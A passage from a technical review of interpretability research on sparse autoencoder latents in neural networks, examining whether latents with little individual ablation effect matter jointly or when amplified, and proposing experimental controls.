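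*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports joint effects smaller than the sum of the single effects, averaging 0.74 of the sum for pairs of latents and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. In most triplets, ablating the third latent after the other two added almost nothing. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but if near-null latents shared an effect, ablating them one at a time should understate it, and the joint effect should be larger than the sum.

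Overlap may not be needed to explain those ratios either. If a readout measures only the size of a change, two changes of length 1 at right angles have a combined length of 1.41, which is 0.71 of the sum of their lengths. For three such changes, the ratio is 0.58. Both values are close to the reported ones. The one triplet that mixed pathways also had a ratio of 0.56, although latents from different pathways should overlap less.

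### Groups whose removal has a large effect

The clearest large effects come from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which studies SAEs with about 65,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The model performs four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier random sequence, outputting the label that the prompt has assigned to trigger words, completing a rule about invented words, and translating a word after seeing a few examples.

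For each task, they kept the latents that fired at the last token in at least 90% of all examples and, for at least 90% of the prompt templates, in at least 90% of that template's queries. This gave groups of 4 to 78 latents. They zeroed each group at the last token, kept the reconstruction error, and tested only examples that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. As controls, they removed 20 other groups of the same size, with similar firing frequency and activation strength.

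The table gives the size of each group, the accuracy after ablating it and, in brackets, the average accuracy after ablating the controls. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from smaller parts of its dictionary alone.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 latents: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5 latents: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4 latents: 64.3% (95.8%) |
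| Labelling | 25 latents: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9 latents: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14 latents: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 78 latents: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22 latents: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20 latents: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27 latents: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14 latents: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16 latents: 66.0% (97.5%) |

The drop ranges from 4.3 to 82.1 points and exceeds the average control drop in all twelve cases. The selected groups contain every latent that passed the consistency thresholds, so the control latents must all have fired less consistently, which makes them a slightly weaker comparison than they appear.

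These results show that the model uses each group as a whole, but not that latents with almost no effect individually have a larger effect together. The researchers didn't ablate the selected latents one at a time, so a single strong latent could account for most of a drop. They also note that the result doesn't show that every selected latent is necessary. Accuracy changes only when the logits cross a threshold, so the nine latents in the labelling task could each have a small, ordinary effect on the logits, and these effects could add up to a wrong answer.

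The ReLU SAE has the largest groups in three of the tasks and the smallest drops in all four. ReLU training may have spread each function over more latents, some of which fire too irregularly to be selected. It may also have left more of the function in the reconstruction error, since its penalty makes activations too small. Repeating the ablations with the error removed, and comparing the results with the intact reconstruction, would help separate these possibilities.

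In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed the contributions of the 50 latents with the largest individual effects, first one at a time and then all together. They then repeated this, removing only the part of each contribution along the residual stream's dominant direction, and again removing only the rest. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats per prediction.

| Removed from the 50 latents | Sum of 50 single ablations | One joint ablation |
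|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| The rest | 5.07 | 1.98 |

For whole contributions, the joint effect is almost equal to the sum of the individual effects, but the other two rows show that this is a coincidence of two opposite effects. Removing one latent's part along the dominant direction has an effect of about 0.006 nats on average, while removing all 50 parts together has 16 times the summed effect. These parts share one direction, and losing any one of them barely changes the output. For the parts that point elsewhere, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, because these parts cancel each other. Removing one upsets the cancellation, while removing all 50 takes out both sides of it.

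This is direct evidence of sharing among SAE latents, and the SAE's error can't have supplied the missing content because these ablations run on the reconstruction. But the shared direction carries the model's huge activations, and no one has shown the same pattern for a direction that represents a word or a topic. The 50 latents are also the ones in the dictionary whose ablation does the most damage, and only parts of their contributions are near-null.

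Evidence from language-specific latents is more mixed. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* removed the directions of the top two French latents. In some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text much more than removing them individually did, which the paper calls synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about the sum of the individual effects. Some of this difference could come from the curvature of the loss, since the two ablations raise the loss most on French text.

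*LangFIR* (2026) ran a similar test with the top two latents for each language in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating them raised the loss substantially in the target language, except in English, where the change was near zero at most layers. The paper suggests that many latents share the English-specific content. Ablating only two latents can't test this, and the result would be the same if the model didn't use those two.

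### Tests in which the latents could not act as a group

A joint ablation can also have a small effect because the latents in it never work together. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It measures the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. An SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on layer 9 at the last token, has latents that fire strongly when one particular name is the answer.

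| Latents ablated together | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to do the task. But the latents belong to different names, and ablating one lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name is the answer and hardly at all otherwise. The ten latents that Munigety ablated one by one belong to ten of the 16 names in the prompts. If all names are equally common, one of these ten is the answer in 10 of 16 prompts, so removing all ten latents should lower the average logit difference by about 0.42, close to the measured 0.39. So on any one prompt, the group ablation removed about one relevant latent, and its result is close to an average of single ablations.

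The right group for "Mary" would contain all the latents that support "Mary" on the same prompt. About 87 latents fire on each prompt, and the 15 that Munigety ablated explain only 31% of the variance of the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. Even removing the right group at layer 9 might not be enough, because Munigety's patching experiments show that an attention head in layer 10, after the ablation, helps bring the right name to the last token.

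Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an image classifier that recognizes 70 families of aircraft, and compared removing a latent with blurring the part of an image where it fires. Sharma selected eight latents for features such as landing gear and cabin windows. Zeroing one of them everywhere in the image lowered the correct aircraft's logit by 0.098 on average and never changed the prediction. Blurring the region around the latent's strongest activation lowered it by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random region changed 4.5% of predictions.

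The gap doesn't measure how much the latent's concept matters, because blurring removes everything visible in that region. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several latents and leaves group ablation to future work. The result of such a test is partly predictable, because only average pooling and the classifier follow the SAE's layer. Later layers therefore have little chance to compensate, and the effects of different latents on a logit should roughly add up. If they do, ablating about 46 latents with the average effect would match the blur. It is therefore plausible that the classifier uses evidence that adds up across many latents.

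Two other studies ablate groups of latents but measure the effect on a probe, so they don't test what the model does with the latents. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a linear probe on SAE latents to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool next. Zeroing the ten most important latents for GPT-OSS 20B changed 4 of the probe's 10 decisions and moved its predicted probability by 0.431 on average. For Gemma 3 27B, zeroing 200 latents changed only 1 of 10 decisions and moved the probability by 0.146.

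Tatsat and Shater conclude that Gemma spreads the signal over more latents, but the difference may come from how they fitted the probes. The GPT-OSS probe uses 200 latents and lasso, a penalty that tends to choose one of several correlated inputs. The Gemma probe uses 2,000 latents and elastic net, which tends to divide the weight among them. The probe's raw score is also a weighted sum of the activations, so removing a group of latents changes it by exactly the sum of their individual effects. The experiment therefore can't be used to detect redundancy that appears only when latents are removed together. It also covers only ten decisions per model. Tatsat and Shater limit the result to the monitor and say that testing the model's own tool calls would require intervening while it generates text.

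*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same limit. Removing 10 latents from one of its SAEs cut the accuracy of a probe that recognizes actions in videos from 20.2% to 10.9%, so the probe depends on a few latents. In some tests, removing 100 latents instead of 10 partly restored accuracy, because the larger group included latents that had counted as evidence against the right answer.

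### A family as inert as its members

The best evidence that a model can leave whole groups of latents unused comes from particle physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that estimates a neutrino's direction from the light it leaves in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarizes each event in a single vector of 256 numbers, and a small network, the direction head, computes the direction from that vector alone. An SAE with 1,024 latents explains 99.4% of the vector's variance.

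Some latents fire on "clean" events, in which few of the recorded light pulses are likely to be noise. Zeroing the best-validated one changed the error in the predicted direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that fire equally often. Zeroing a pair of these latents changed the error by 0.03°, and zeroing a family of 194, almost a fifth of the dictionary, changed it by −0.02°. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°, so the head does depend on the vector.

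This is more convincing than a null result in a language model for three reasons. First, the direction head has no other input, so the information can't reach it by another route. Second, the reconstruction error has little room for a backup copy of the information, since replacing the vector with its reconstruction changes the direction by only 0.65°. Third, removing the same latents has a large effect on an uncertainty head, which Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained on the same vector to predict how wrong the estimated direction is. Removing the single latent multiplied this head's estimate of one plus the error in degrees by about 1.36, and removing the family multiplied it by about 2.2. The ablation therefore removed information that a network can use but the direction head doesn't.

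They also trained SAEs to preserve the direction head's output instead of the vector. The two SAEs trained only for this had no latent for bright, clean events. The best match scored about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on the model's output need fewer latents.

The family result held for three of the four SAEs trained from different seeds. In the fourth, zeroing the family changed the output by about 10° because the family included a latent that matters for reconstructing the vector but doesn't represent clean events. A large group can therefore appear important because of one member that doesn't belong in it. A language model also uses its activations for many purposes, so a group that is inert for one could still matter for another, just as the 194 latents matter to one head and not to the other.

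### How the choice of group changes the result

In their experiment on true and false statements, Tiwari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the 16 latents to ablate. One group had the decoder directions most aligned with the truth probe. Another had the largest gradients of the difference between the model's "True" and "False" logits, and a further group ranked highly on both measures. They chose the last group with a trained mask that selects latents by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on both alignment and activation.

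| Basis for choosing the 16 latents | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe (learned mask) | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Alignment with the probe and gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Only 2 of the top 16 latents for alignment are also in the top 16 for gradient, though chance would give 0.02. Ablating the most aligned latents moved the probe's reading more than three times as much as ablating the group that ranked highly on both measures, but changed half as many answers. This was despite removing 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the other group. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that alignment with a probe doesn't identify the latents that drive behaviour.

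The learned mask complicates that conclusion, as they acknowledge. It uses only information from the probe and the activations, and it changed the most answers. The aligned group may therefore have had a weak effect mainly because its selection ignored how strongly the latents fire. The gradient ranking also ignores this, because it measures the effect of changing an activation, not the activation's size.

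The mask's 17.6% is also close to the 18.1% that Tiwari and colleagues got by removing the whole probe direction. The earlier comparison between that direction and the aligned latents left open whether the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for the rest of the effect. Since removing 16 better-chosen latents nearly closes the gap, the choice of latents explains most of it, and there is little sign here that the error limits how much of the effect latents can reproduce. The two ablations may not change the same answers, though.

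Removing more latents doesn't always increase the effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the latents that ranked highly on both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 latents and then fell to 10% at 126. The average lead of "True" over "False" fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then rose to 1.87, because the last latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only the full group would have shown a modest effect and missed the peak.

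The studies in this section chose their groups in ways that favour different results. For the Gemma-2-2B tasks, the researchers selected latents that fire on nearly every prompt, so the latents fire together and ablating them almost always removes something. But they selected and ablated only at the last token, so they would miss latents that act from earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues found to be common. Munigety ranked latents by how exclusively they respond to one name, so the latents in that group never fire together. That ranking also favoured weak latents. Ablating the latent for "Sid", the most selective of the ten at 321 to 1, lowered the logit difference by only 0.34, while ablating the one for "Jane", at 19 to 1, lowered it by 1.16.

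### A test over a whole dictionary

None of these experiments takes the latents in a dictionary that have almost no effect individually and measures their combined effect. Shu and colleagues came closest when they zeroed a bottom-ranked group of latents and found the model's answers almost unchanged, but they measured the output only coarsely and ranked latents by an estimate rather than by ablating each one.

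A decisive test would first ablate each latent on its own, at every token where it fires, and record how all the logits change at that token and later ones. Researchers should select the near-null latents using one half of the text and measure their effects on the other half. Otherwise, some latents would be selected only because their effects happened to be small in that sample.

The next step is to remove all the near-null latents that fire at each token together. If 59 latents fire at a token, this adds one run to the 59 single ablations, while testing every pair would take 1,711. Suppose 50 of the 59 are near-null, each with a KL of 0.0001. If their effects on the logits are unrelated, the joint KL should be about 0.005. If they all push the same logits in the same direction, it could reach 0.25, and a value well above that would point to a nonlinear response. A value far below 0.005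 would mean that the effects cancel, so researchers should also test random subsets, in which the same latents are less likely to offset one another.

Ablating the latents together may remove a long vector, which could disrupt the model regardless of what the latents represent. The controls therefore need to match that vector's length. They also need to point along the difference between two real activations, as in the follow-ups to Gurnee's test of reconstruction errors, instead of in a random direction.

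If ablating the group has a large effect, the next step is to find which latents share it. One option is to halve the group repeatedly, each time keeping the half with the larger effect, but this fails when the latents that matter end up in different halves. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes another option, for SAEs trained on an image model. It uses regression to approximate one latent's contribution in one SAE as a weighted sum of the contributions of all latents in a second SAE. If the second SAE has split that latent's content, the replacement consists of several latents. The same regression within one SAE, leaving out the original latent, would show which other latents can supply its content.

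*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures how much of the variance in a model's behaviour the effects of single latents leave unexplained. The method keeps a random subset of the latents, including each one independently with the same probability, and records the model's behaviour for many such subsets. It then finds the best additive fit, in which each latent contributes a fixed amount. The additivity residual is the share of the variance that this fit misses. A residual of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variance, and adding a term for each pair shows how much of the rest comes from pairs. If the later layers respond linearly, the residual is zero. But strong latents dominate the variance, so a few near-null latents could interact strongly and barely change the residual for a whole dictionary. To detect such interactions, researchers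 should vary only the near-null latents and keep the others in place.

If removing the group has only a small effect, the model may not use those latents, or its response may still be saturated by what remains in the reconstruction error. To distinguish these, researchers would have to repeat the joint ablation without the error, as for single latents. For a group with a known concept, they should also check that the ablation removed it, for example by training a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe can no longer find the concept and the output is the same, the model doesn't use the concept on that text. If the probe still finds it, the ablation was incomplete, and the unchanged output doesn't show whether the model uses the concept.

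## Whether near-null latents change the output when amplified

Researchers can also test a near-null latent by adding more of it instead of removing it. In steering, they add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and let the later layers run:

$$x' = x + c\,d_i$$

If later layers don't use a latent's direction, adding a moderate multiple of that direction to the activations should not change the output. If other latents or the reconstruction error carry the same content, the addition can still change the output, because it adds to what they supply. It can also have an effect when the latent was inactive at the tested token, because it supplies an activation that the text did not.

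Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation partly because, they argue, ablation misses a latent's role when several latents carry the same content or when the model can recover the information from another token. In a preliminary check on Gemma-3-4B-IT, ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour they already knew was tied to it.

### Why removal and amplification can disagree

When amplifying a near-null latent changes the output, the most common reason is that amplification moves the activation much further than ablation does. Ablation sets $c = -a_i$, so it moves the activation only as far as the latent's own contribution. Danilov and colleagues steer with $c$ equal to plus or minus twice the latent's peak activation at every token. For a latent that fires at a tenth of its peak, this push is 20 times as long as the vector that ablation removes, so by the quadratic rule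 its KL would be about 400 times as large.

In the earlier example of five latents that each raise the logit of "is" by 0.2, doubling one latent raises the logit by another 0.2 and gives a KL of about 0.004, as small as the KL from ablating it. Adding ten times its activation raises the logit by 2, which takes the probability of "is" from 0.7 to 0.95 and gives a KL of 0.30. Amplifying a redundant latent therefore changes the output noticeably only if the amplification is large. A latent that shares its content with no other but contributes only 0.2 logits would give the same results, so amplification can't be used to distinguish redundancy from a weak contribution.

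Ablating a latent can have a larger effect than amplifying it by the same amount. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey multiplied the activations of firing latents by 0 or by 2 in a small four-layer transformer and measured the rise in loss. Both edits move the activation by the same distance, in opposite directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that ablation had a much greater effect than doubling. They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where pushes that subtract the original activation changed the output more than pushes that don't. So when steering with a latent changes the output and ablating it doesn't, the cause is more likely the larger size of the steering push than its opposite direction.

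The output may also stay nearly flat as an activation starts to change, then shift abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moves gradually from one real activation to another after a model's first layer and measures the output. It finds regions where the output barely changes, with sharp shifts at their boundaries. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size.

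Suppose later layers are unaffected by the first 5 units of movement along a direction and then respond with 0.2 logits per unit. Ablating a latent that fires at 4 doesn't change the output, but moving 15 units along the direction changes the logit by 2. The latent is useful for steering even though the output doesn't depend on it when it fires at 4. Removing several such latents together could cause more than 5 units of movement, which is one way a joint ablation can have a larger effect than the sum of the single ablations.

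It isn't clear that individual latents have thresholds like this, below which the output doesn't respond to them, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) leaves the question open. It builds artificial activations by adding up SAE latents and finds that they lack the flat regions that surround real activations, where small changes barely affect the output. This holds even when the artificial activations match statistical properties of real ones.

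Amplification can also miss an effect where the model's response is flat. In the earlier example of the saturated neuron, raising the concept from 10 units to 30 changes nothing. Amplifying a latent at a token where its concept is already strong may therefore leave the output unchanged even though the model depends on the concept. Amplifying it where the concept is absent avoids this but may create a combination of activations that no text produces.

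### An artificial model with known features

Nobody knows in advance which directions a language model's later layers use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* avoids this problem by training a toy model on made-up inputs with 32 features. Each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the input $x$ into 8 numbers, $h = Wx$, and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The loss weights some features more than others, and the trained model drops the 10 least important and represents the other 22.

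The audit then trains TopK SAEs with 128 latents on $h$ and matches each feature to the latent whose decoder direction has the highest absolute cosine similarity with the feature's direction. A feature counts as recovered if this similarity is at least 0.90.

The audit tests each matched latent in two ways. The ablation test uses inputs where only the matched feature is present, and divides the fall in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. The steering test uses inputs where the feature is absent, forces the latent to a fixed value with the sign of the match, and computes the same ratio for the rise in the feature's output. A ratio near 1 means the intervention changes the target output about as much as it changes the others on average.

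The better SAE, which lets 4 latents fire at a time, recovered all 22 features, with a median ratio of 134 for ablation and 38 for steering. Two of the features matched latents with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but these latents never fired in 500 samples where the feature was present. Ablating them had no effect on the features, but steering with them gave ratios of 310 and 203, far above the steering median of 38.

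The cause is a pair of features with opposite directions. Call the direction of feature 1 $u$, with length 1. The direction of feature 8 is almost exactly $-u$ (the cosine similarity is −0.9998). Ignoring the bias, the model works as follows:

| Present | $h$ | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 0.6 | $0.6u$ | 0.6 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.6) = 0$ |
| Feature 8 at 0.6 | $-0.6u$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.6) = 0$ | 0.6 |
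| Both at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One dimension can represent both features because ReLU removes the negative output. This fails only when both features are present, which happens in 0.25% of inputs.

Latent 78 of the SAE has a decoder direction close to $u$ and is the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8. Its raw score is positive when feature 1 is present, so it fires, but negative when feature 8 is present, so the encoder sets it to zero. Ablating it has no effect where feature 8 is tested but gives a ratio of 535 when feature 1 is present, so it isn't near-null in general.

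Steering works because the audit sets the latent to a negative value, for example −1, which adds $-u$ to $h$ and raises the output for feature 8 to 1. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative activation, but the resulting $h$ is ordinary because feature 8 produces the same vector. A positive value would raise the output for feature 1 and leave the output for feature 8 at zero. An early version of the audit's code steered a latent of the opposite sign in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero.

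The audit concludes that the SAE learned one latent for the shared axis, but the reconstruction loss suggests that other latents help reconstruct features 5 and 8. A feature with a direction of length 1 would add about 0.017 to the mean squared error if no latent fired for it, because it is present 5% of the time with a mean squared value of 1/3. Two such features would add 0.033, but SAEs of this type had a total loss of only 0.011 in earlier training runs. A latent close to $-u$ would reconstruct features 5 and 8, but the matching would still pick latent 78 if that latent's cosine similarity were slightly higher. The two null results may therefore come from matching features to the wrong latents.

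The results for a deliberately degraded SAE, with 13 latents firing at a time, are less stable. In the first run, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The abstract describes these as 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar, but the audit lists only one of the 17 as passing it. SAEs of this type recovered about 11% of features in that run, or two or three of the 22. After the audit switched to a reproducible training procedure, the degraded SAE recovered 18 features, of which 3 were inert, all of them opposite pairs. On a different computer, 4 of 19 were inert. The drop from 17 to 3 reflects both a retrained SAE and a stricter definition, and 17 of 22 is a poor estimate of how often recovered features are inert.

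The audit also tested an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. Even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired. The median ratios were 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, with confidence intervals that include 1. The high ratios in the toy model come from a setting where every feature has its own output.

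### Latents that follow the input and latents that drive the output

In language models too, amplifying many latents has little effect, at least on the tokens researchers check. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. They scored the vocabulary with each latent's decoder direction, as Liu and Deng do, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

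A latent's input score measures whether it fires on those same tokens. The score is calculated from up to 100 texts that activate the latent strongly, as the share of texts in which the token with the strongest activation is among the 20.

The output score measures whether amplification promotes the 20 tokens. On the neutral prompt "In my experience," they raise the latent's activation by ten times the activation of the most active latent on the prompt. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and multiply its probability $p$ by a factor that depends on its rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

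$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ after amplifying the latent minus $P$ before. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the rank factor for a token ranked 100th is 0.9996, so the score is close to the change in probability. The intervention also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error, but this is unlikely to raise the probabilities of the latent's own top tokens.

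In the first half of the layers, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In the layers between, both scores are low. A few latents score high on both. About 60% of the sampled latents had an output score below 0.01, even when amplified this strongly.

A latent with a low output score can still affect later layers, so we can't conclude that they ignore 60% of latents. Arad and colleagues describe a latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers clearly respond to the direction, but the word they promote isn't among the 20 tokens that the score checks. The latent for "cat" in the earlier example would have the same problem. By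 contrast, a latent at layer 22 with "hair" among its top tokens has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose latents for steering. They counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random brought no significant improvement. The test favours the output score somewhat, because the count and the score use the same 20 tokens. Choosing by output score also raised the average among later-layer latents alone, from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the gain isn't only a difference between early and late layers.

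The AxBench benchmark gives a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. The results are for the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE result that AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
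| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their best result with the one AxBench reported. Compared with their own rerun, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered scores also average over fewer concepts, since a concept drops out when its latent fails the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

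### Whether interpretable latents steer better

If amplifying near-null latents with clear meanings were enough to change the output, SAEs with more interpretable latents should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five activation rules and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it. They measured steering by AxBench scores on 100 latents per SAE.

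The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 latents firing per token (0.54) and absent among those with 520 or more.

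The correlation compares averages of whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an interpretable latent steers better than an uninterpretable one in the same SAE. Their method of choosing latents gives a more direct result. They amplify one latent and measure the change in the average log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens. Most latents barely change this average, but a minority raise or lower it a lot.

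This readout can also be near zero when the effect on the output is large. Suppose a push swaps the probabilities of "is" and "are", from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7. The average log-probability of the top two tokens stays the same, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.34.

Choosing latents from the tails raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which probably exaggerates the gains. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the three models' average scores improve by only 41%, 37% and 13%.

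They then compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selecting latents and found a correlation of −0.069, which isn't distinguishable from zero. They take this to mean that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the best latents. But a percentage gain depends on the starting score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve. The result supports the weaker conclusion that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection.

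### Comparing SAE directions with random ones

Moving an activation far enough in almost any direction changes a model's output, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret without a control. Lee and Heimersheim measured this effect in GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of web text. At every token, they moved the activation entering layer 6 along a chosen direction by up to 101 units and averaged the resulting KL divergence. The largest shifts exceeded the average distance between two real activations at that layer, which is about 82 units.

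For each text, they picked random latents that fire somewhere in the data but not in that text. Single-latent ablation can't test these latents' directions, because they are inactive where the output is read. They compared these directions with two kinds of random direction. The first is uniformly random. The second is the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations, so it points mostly along directions in which activations vary.

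The SAE directions changed the output more than uniformly random ones in every SAE tested. Against the second control, the result depended on the SAE. Directions from SAEs with fewer latents firing per token had larger effects, and directions from some types of SAE had smaller effects than the control. The advantage over uniformly random directions may therefore come largely from SAE directions lying where activations vary. In a longer forum post on the same experiments, Daniel (2024) similarly suggests that sparser SAEs have larger effects because their directions may be closer to those with the most variance. Daniel also reports that latents that fire in the text generally showed the same pattern.

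The result for end-to-end SAEs fits poorly with the view that standard SAEs use many latents for directions that barely affect the model's output. Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve that output, so the directions they learn should affect it more on average. At a similar number of firing latents (27.5 to 31.4 per token), the purely end-to-end directions had the smallest effect and the standard ones the largest, at least when activations were pushed only a short distance. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the end-to-end directions are more like uniformly random ones. The comparison also pushes the same distance along every direction, although latents in different SAEs may fire at different strengths.

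We also can't tell from their averages how many latents are inert when amplified. Ablation effects are highly skewed, and if amplification effects are too, a few sensitive directions could raise the mean far above the effect of a typical latent. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that the mean may hide differences between directions.

As a control, Danilov and colleagues put random directions through their steering screen. The screen steers with each direction, both positively and negatively, on three sets of four prompts, with three generations per prompt and sign. A direction passes if a language model judges that the same effect appears in at least 10 of 12 texts for at least two of the six combinations of prompt set and sign. They tested 50 uniformly random directions per layer, scaled to the peak activations of real latents. Of these, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer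 22.

So a visible, repeatable change is weak evidence that a latent's direction is special, and the content of the change is better evidence. Among the random directions that passed the screen, 69–85% had no consistent effect across most prompt types, compared with 21–26% of the selected latents. A few of the latents made a character in a role-play start behaving like an AI assistant, but none of the random directions did. Uniformly random directions are the weaker of the two controls that Lee and Heimersheim used, so random directions matched to the covariance of real activations might pass the screen more often.

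### What a successful push establishes

If steering along a latent's direction has a specific effect that matched random directions don't have, later layers can respond to that direction. They may still not respond to it on ordinary text, for example because the latent never fires strongly enough there. Steering may also affect circuits that normally get their input from a different latent with a similar direction or, as with latent 78, from activations on the opposite side of the same axis.

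Finding no effect from amplifying a latent is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use it than finding no effect from ablating it, because a backup copy of the information can't hide the effect of amplification. But amplifying a latent the model does use can still have no effect if the response is saturated, the sign is wrong, the prompt gives the model no reason to use the information, or the readout checks the wrong tokens. For example, a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," is a poor test of a latent that the model needs only for spelling a word.

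To find out whether the model uses the direction $d_i$, researchers would have to vary how far they push activations along it and combine this with removing everything along $d_i$. The table gives the results expected if the content lies along $d_i$ and researchers measure the whole output distribution.

| Why ablation does little | Push as large as the latent's usual activation | Much larger push | Removing everything along the direction |
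|---|---|---|---|
| Other latents or the error hold the same content | Small effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| The response is already saturated | No effect | No effect | Large effect |
| The output is flat for small changes | No effect | Abrupt effect | No effect, unless the change crosses the boundary |
| The latent was silent at the tested token | Effect, if the model can use it there | Large effect | Little effect |
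| Later layers ignore the direction | No effect | No effect until the push disrupts the model | No effect |

Amplification experiments should measure a latent's usual activation on tokens where it fires, and stop amplifying near its highest observed activation. Beyond that, even a direction that later layers don't use may change the output, because the final normalization rescales the whole vector. Arad and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lee and Heimersheim all amplified latents without also ablating them one at a time, so their results can't show whether the latents that do little when ablated are the same ones that do little when amplified.
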